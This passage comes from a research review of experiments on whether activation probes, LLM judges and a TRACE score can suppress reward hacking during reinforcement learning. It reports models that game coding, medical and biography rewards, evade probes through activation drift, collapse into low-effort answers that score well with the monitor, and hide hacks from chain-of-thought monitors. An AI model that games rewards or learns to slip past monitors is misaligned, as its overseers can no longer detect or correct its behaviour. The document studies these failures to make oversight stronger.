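|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 1.24 |
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 1.91 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.20 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 90% | 10% | 2.40 |

The simulated monitor with 70% accuracy provides slightly less deterrence than the probe and much less than the judge, yet it did at least as well as both. This supports the explanation that a monitor's effectiveness depends on whether the model can learn its pattern of errors, but doesn't prove it, because the simulated monitor also flags 30% of honest responses. The earlier experiments suggested that such random penalties may delay hacking by weakening the effect of the first few successful hacks.

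A comparison of real judges avoids that problem. Before training, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 performed almost identically, with accuracies of 85.7% and 85.2% and recalls of 67.3% and 67.0%. During training, GLM 5.1, the more capable model, lost less accuracy. The models trained with it hacked less and solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen. Wong and colleagues tested four judges and say they would need to test more to be sure that capability explains the difference.

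Letting the judge reason before scoring had no consistent effect. Qwen became more accurate at the end of training, while GLM 5.1 became less accurate.

The judges' errors followed patterns. Wong and colleagues tested whether each of 70 features of the text was related to the Qwen judge's accuracy on hacks, and found a statistically significant relationship for 37, when chance would produce three or four. Each relationship was weak by itself, and the significance levels are approximate because responses from the same run are not independent.

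Some of these weaknesses affect more than one judge. In the first three runs with the Qwen judge, its accuracy dropped by 43%. Wong and colleagues then gave the same responses to three judges that had not been used in training.

| Judge | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −34% | −50% to −19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −33% | −51% to −14% |
| GLM 5.1 | −30% | −48% to −12% |

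A developer who replaced the judge after training, or asked several judges to vote, would therefore recover only part of the lost accuracy. The intervals are wide, and all the judges used the same prompt. Wong and colleagues note that stronger judges or better prompts might not share the weakness.

### Why an earlier probe succeeded

In *Steering RL Training*, a probe penalty prevented hacking in every run. The two experiments used the same model and loophole but differed in several ways.

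| | *Steering RL Training* | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's training data | Hacks of this and two similar loopholes | Deception in unrelated datasets |
| AUC before training | 0.99 | 0.84 on coding responses |
| Runs | 3 | 10 |
| Training steps | 200 | 400 |
| Result | No run learned to hack | Most runs learned to hack |

Longer training can't be the whole explanation, because in the newer runs the model was evading the probe within 200 steps. Luck is another possible explanation, since a monitor that fails in half of all runs would still succeed in three runs in a row one time in eight.

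The training data is the most likely cause. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs of the coding environment. When they repeated those three runs with the probe as a penalty, the model did not learn to hack in any of them, and the average drift was zero. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven runs with other data orders. These runs used easier problems, though, some of which overlapped with those in the probe's training data, so the probe had some advantages besides better examples.

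The seven new runs had an average drift of −0.32, at least as large as the −0.24 in the runs with the probe trained on deception. The model had therefore learned to lower its probe scores even though it wasn't hacking. *Steering RL Training* did not measure drift, so its probe may have lost some of its ability to recognize hacks unnoticed. To avoid drift completely, a developer would have to record the hacks from a run and repeat that run with a new probe, which Wong and colleagues consider too expensive for most commercial training.

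### Too little pressure and too much

A stronger penalty gives the model more reason to stop hacking, but also more reason to evade the monitor. Wong and colleagues measure this pressure during the first 20 steps, before hacking emerges:

monitor reward dominance = average size of the penalty ÷ average reward for format and correctness

Suppose the model solves 20% of problems and so earns an average of 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1 before penalties. If the monitor flags 5% of responses and deducts 3 points for each, the average penalty is 0.15. Dividing this by 1.1 gives a dominance of 0.14. If the monitor flags 60%, the average penalty is 1.8 and the dominance is 1.64. Whether the monitor flags a response then affects the reward more than whether the code works.

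The researchers varied the size of the penalty (half, equal to or double the reward for a correct solution), the threshold for flagging a response, and how they used the monitor's score. Besides screening and the standard penalty for flagged responses, they tried a progressive penalty, which reduces every response's reward in proportion to its score.

Higher dominance was associated with fewer runs that hacked or collapsed (a correlation of −0.65) and with more drift away from the probe (−0.24, because drift is recorded as a negative number). Dominance accounts for about 42% of the variation in hacking or collapse but only 6% of the variation in drift, so it is a poor predictor of drift.

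Small or rare penalties did not reduce hacking. Hacking still earned a high reward despite the occasional penalty, so evading the monitor was unnecessary. For example, the probe with the strictest threshold caught only 13% of hacks, so a penalty of 3 would lower the reward for a hack by about 0.4 points on average.

With strong penalties, some runs stopped producing correct solutions. This happened in 40% of runs that combined the double penalty with a progressive one. Suppose fifteen of sixteen responses to a hard problem are honest failures with a monitor score of 0.5. Each response earns 0.5 before a penalty of 6 times its monitor score, so these fifteen each receive 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. The last response makes no real attempt and has a monitor score of 0.05, so it receives 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87, the same as a lone correct solution would get without a monitor.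 Training then teaches the model to produce responses with low monitor scores, whether or not they solve the problem.

Wong and colleagues treat this collapse as a form of evasion. In the runs that collapsed against a probe, drift averaged −0.62, more than twice the level in ordinary runs with the probe penalty. Only 12 of the 670 runs collapsed, and two of those collapses were unrelated to a monitor.

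In one run with a low threshold, the model never learned to hack, but the probe became worse at detecting hacks. At the start, the probe flagged about 60% of responses, all of them honest, and by step 400 it flagged almost none. The drop in false positives made the probe look more accurate. But the model's activations had drifted by −0.2, and when the researchers tested the probe on known hacks, its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%. If the model had discovered the loophole later, the probe would have missed about half the hacks.

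This result comes from a single run, but it is a good reason to track drift during training. Developers can calculate drift without knowing which responses are hacks, because they only need to run the same text through the original model.

### Changes that reduced hacking

Screening excludes flagged responses from the policy update instead of penalising them, so the model has no incentive to lower a probe's score. This eliminated representation drift with probes, though the models could still learn hacks that the probe already missed. Screening brought no benefit with judges.

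Training on easier problems helped with and without a monitor. Wong and colleagues compared three training sets of equal size, whose problems the model could initially solve 20%, 38% and 49% of the time. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack in every run on the hardest set and in 60% of runs on the easiest. Hacking started about 70 steps later on the easiest set, and models trained on that set solved about 4 percentage points more of the same test problems. Training for another 400 steps changed little, so the easier problems had done more than delay the hacking.

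This is probably because correct solutions reduce a hack's advantage. A hack has an advantage of 3.87 when the other fifteen attempts all fail, but only 1 when seven of them are correct. A higher solve rate also makes the deterrence condition easier to meet. The extra penalty for a hack has to exceed 2.4 at a solve rate of 20%, but only 1.53 at 49%. The Qwen judge, at 1.91, would be strong enough only for the easy problems. Rewarding partly correct code, another way to give honest attempts more credit, had no clear effect.

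The researchers then applied what they had learned to the medical and biography environments. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and switched from penalties to screening with the probe. The table compares the results with those from training without a monitor.

| Environment | Monitor | Original design | Improved design |
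|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Probe | No reduction in hacking | Hacking down 22.4 points |
| Medical | Judge | Some reduction | Hacking down 23.2 points |
| Biography | Probe | No reduction | Hacking down 9 points |
| Biography | Judge | No reduction | Hacking down 86.2 points |

In the medical environment, both improved designs reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the judge did not lower it. Each change contributed to the result.

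Much of the gain probably came from catching more hacks. The original medical probe had a recall of 18% on the test data, and the improved version had 75%. However, the improved probe also had a false-positive rate of 48%, so screening discarded almost half of the honest responses. Screening on that scale had allowed hacking to emerge in the earlier coding runs. The medical runs may have avoided this because the model could initially answer 56% of the easier questions.

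The biography probe remained weak, detecting 68% of hacks in the test data but only about 30% of those that emerged in training. Easier subjects and screening made the results slightly worse. The judge needed both the lower threshold and the more capable model.

Models trained with the successful biography judge no longer filled their biographies with invented facts, but their claims were still less reliable than those of models trained without the loophole. They scored 0.32 for correctness, compared with 0.49.

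The advice also assumes some knowledge of the hack. Wong and colleagues set the thresholds using examples from the medical and biography environments. They suggest that a developer could instead use the share of responses flagged in the first 15 to 20 steps, which is a reasonable estimate of the false-positive rate if the model rarely hacks at the start. All the results come from one small model and loopholes the researchers could check. A larger model might find more sophisticated ways to evade a monitor.

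A model cannot exploit a monitor that makes no mistakes. In the number game that Khalifa and colleagues designed, the monitor is nearly error-free, and penalties kept hacking below 20%. Larger penalties also reduced hacking on programming benchmarks outside the training environment, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems. Few real tasks allow checks as exact as the game's.

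### Training against the TRACE score

A developer could also penalise responses with high TRACE scores. Wang and colleagues expect the model to respond by learning hacks that need the full reasoning. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.

The closest experiment is by Wang, Pham and colleagues, who used TRACE to select honest-looking responses for fine-tuning, with mixed results. They selected the responses once, from a model that had never been rewarded for a low TRACE score. Their results therefore show how well TRACE filters out existing hacks, but not how the hacks would change under repeated penalties.

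TRACE may be harder to evade than a judge, because rewording the reasoning wouldn't be enough to lower the score. The model would have to change the answers it gives when interrupted. But reinforcement learning could teach it to do that, since the penalty would depend on those answers. The probe experiments suggest this is a risk, because the model learned to change its activations from reward alone.

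A TRACE penalty would also apply to honest responses that overthink, so it might discourage the model from checking its answers. Raising the penalty enough to deter hacking would also increase this side effect.

### Reasoning that stops revealing hacks

Wong and colleagues' experiments involved no chain of thought, but many developers rely on reading it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that a model penalised for hacks detected in its reasoning can keep hacking after its reasoning stops revealing the hacks. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found that reasoning can become less revealing even when the monitor reads only the output.

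This is plausible because the same model writes both the reasoning and the response, so a habit learned in one can spread to the other. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) observed such a spread, although it made the learned patterns appear in the reasoning rather than hiding them. The study trained models with a preference reward model, which scores responses by how likely people are to prefer them. Patterns that the reward model favoured spread to most responses and also to the reasoning, which it never scored.

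Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward therefore reduces but doesn't remove the pressure on it. TRACE might still be useful then, as long as its score also stays out of the reward.

Inoculation prompting avoids this pressure because it does not penalise hacks. A hack earns its full reward whether or not a monitor would have caught it, so the model gains nothing by hiding it. The risk is instead the conditional misalignment described earlier, which a monitor not used in training would have a fair chance of catching.

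### Updating a monitor or keeping it out of training

One response to evasion is to change the monitor as the model changes. Dynalize, a method from the study of preference reward models, does this by looking for new patterns of hacking during training and adding penalties for them. It suppressed patterns that spread to most responses without it. Retraining the reward model on the same patterns did not prevent hacking and barely changed the reward model's accuracy on test data (78.5% before and 78.6% after).

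Dynalize can penalise a hack only after it has appeared in the model's responses, and a judge must read every rollout, which adds computation. The model could also learn to evade the judge that produces the new penalties. Frequent updates give it less time to do so but don't rule it out.

The alternative is to keep at least one monitor out of training. Jiang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B with various detectors as penalties. By step 240, the AUC of a detector based on the words in the response had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, meaning that it usually ranked hacks as more honest than honest responses. A probe kept out of training still flagged 96% of the hacks. When another fixed detector was used as the penalty, the model did not learn to evade it within the same 240 steps.

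The judges that Wong and colleagues kept out of training did much worse, losing about a third of their accuracy, probably because they read the same text as the judge used in training, had the same instructions and shared many of its weaknesses. The probe used activations rather than the words on which the penalty was based. These two experiments suggest, but don't establish, that a monitor kept in reserve should use different evidence from the monitor in the reward.

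The strongest argument for keeping one monitor out of training is that a developer otherwise can't tell whether a drop in flags means the model has stopped hacking or has learned to evade the monitor used in training. This is also why METR found it reassuring that OpenAI does not train against the chain of thought.

A reserved monitor does nothing to discourage hacking. When it raises an alarm, the developer has to find the loophole, fix it and perhaps repeat the training. The developer may also be tempted to keep adjusting the training until the alarms stop, which would gradually select for models that evade the reserved monitor too. This selection pressure is much weaker than the pressure from a penalty, which gives the model feedback on 102,400 responses in a run of 400 steps. But it grows each time the developer uses the monitor to choose between runs.
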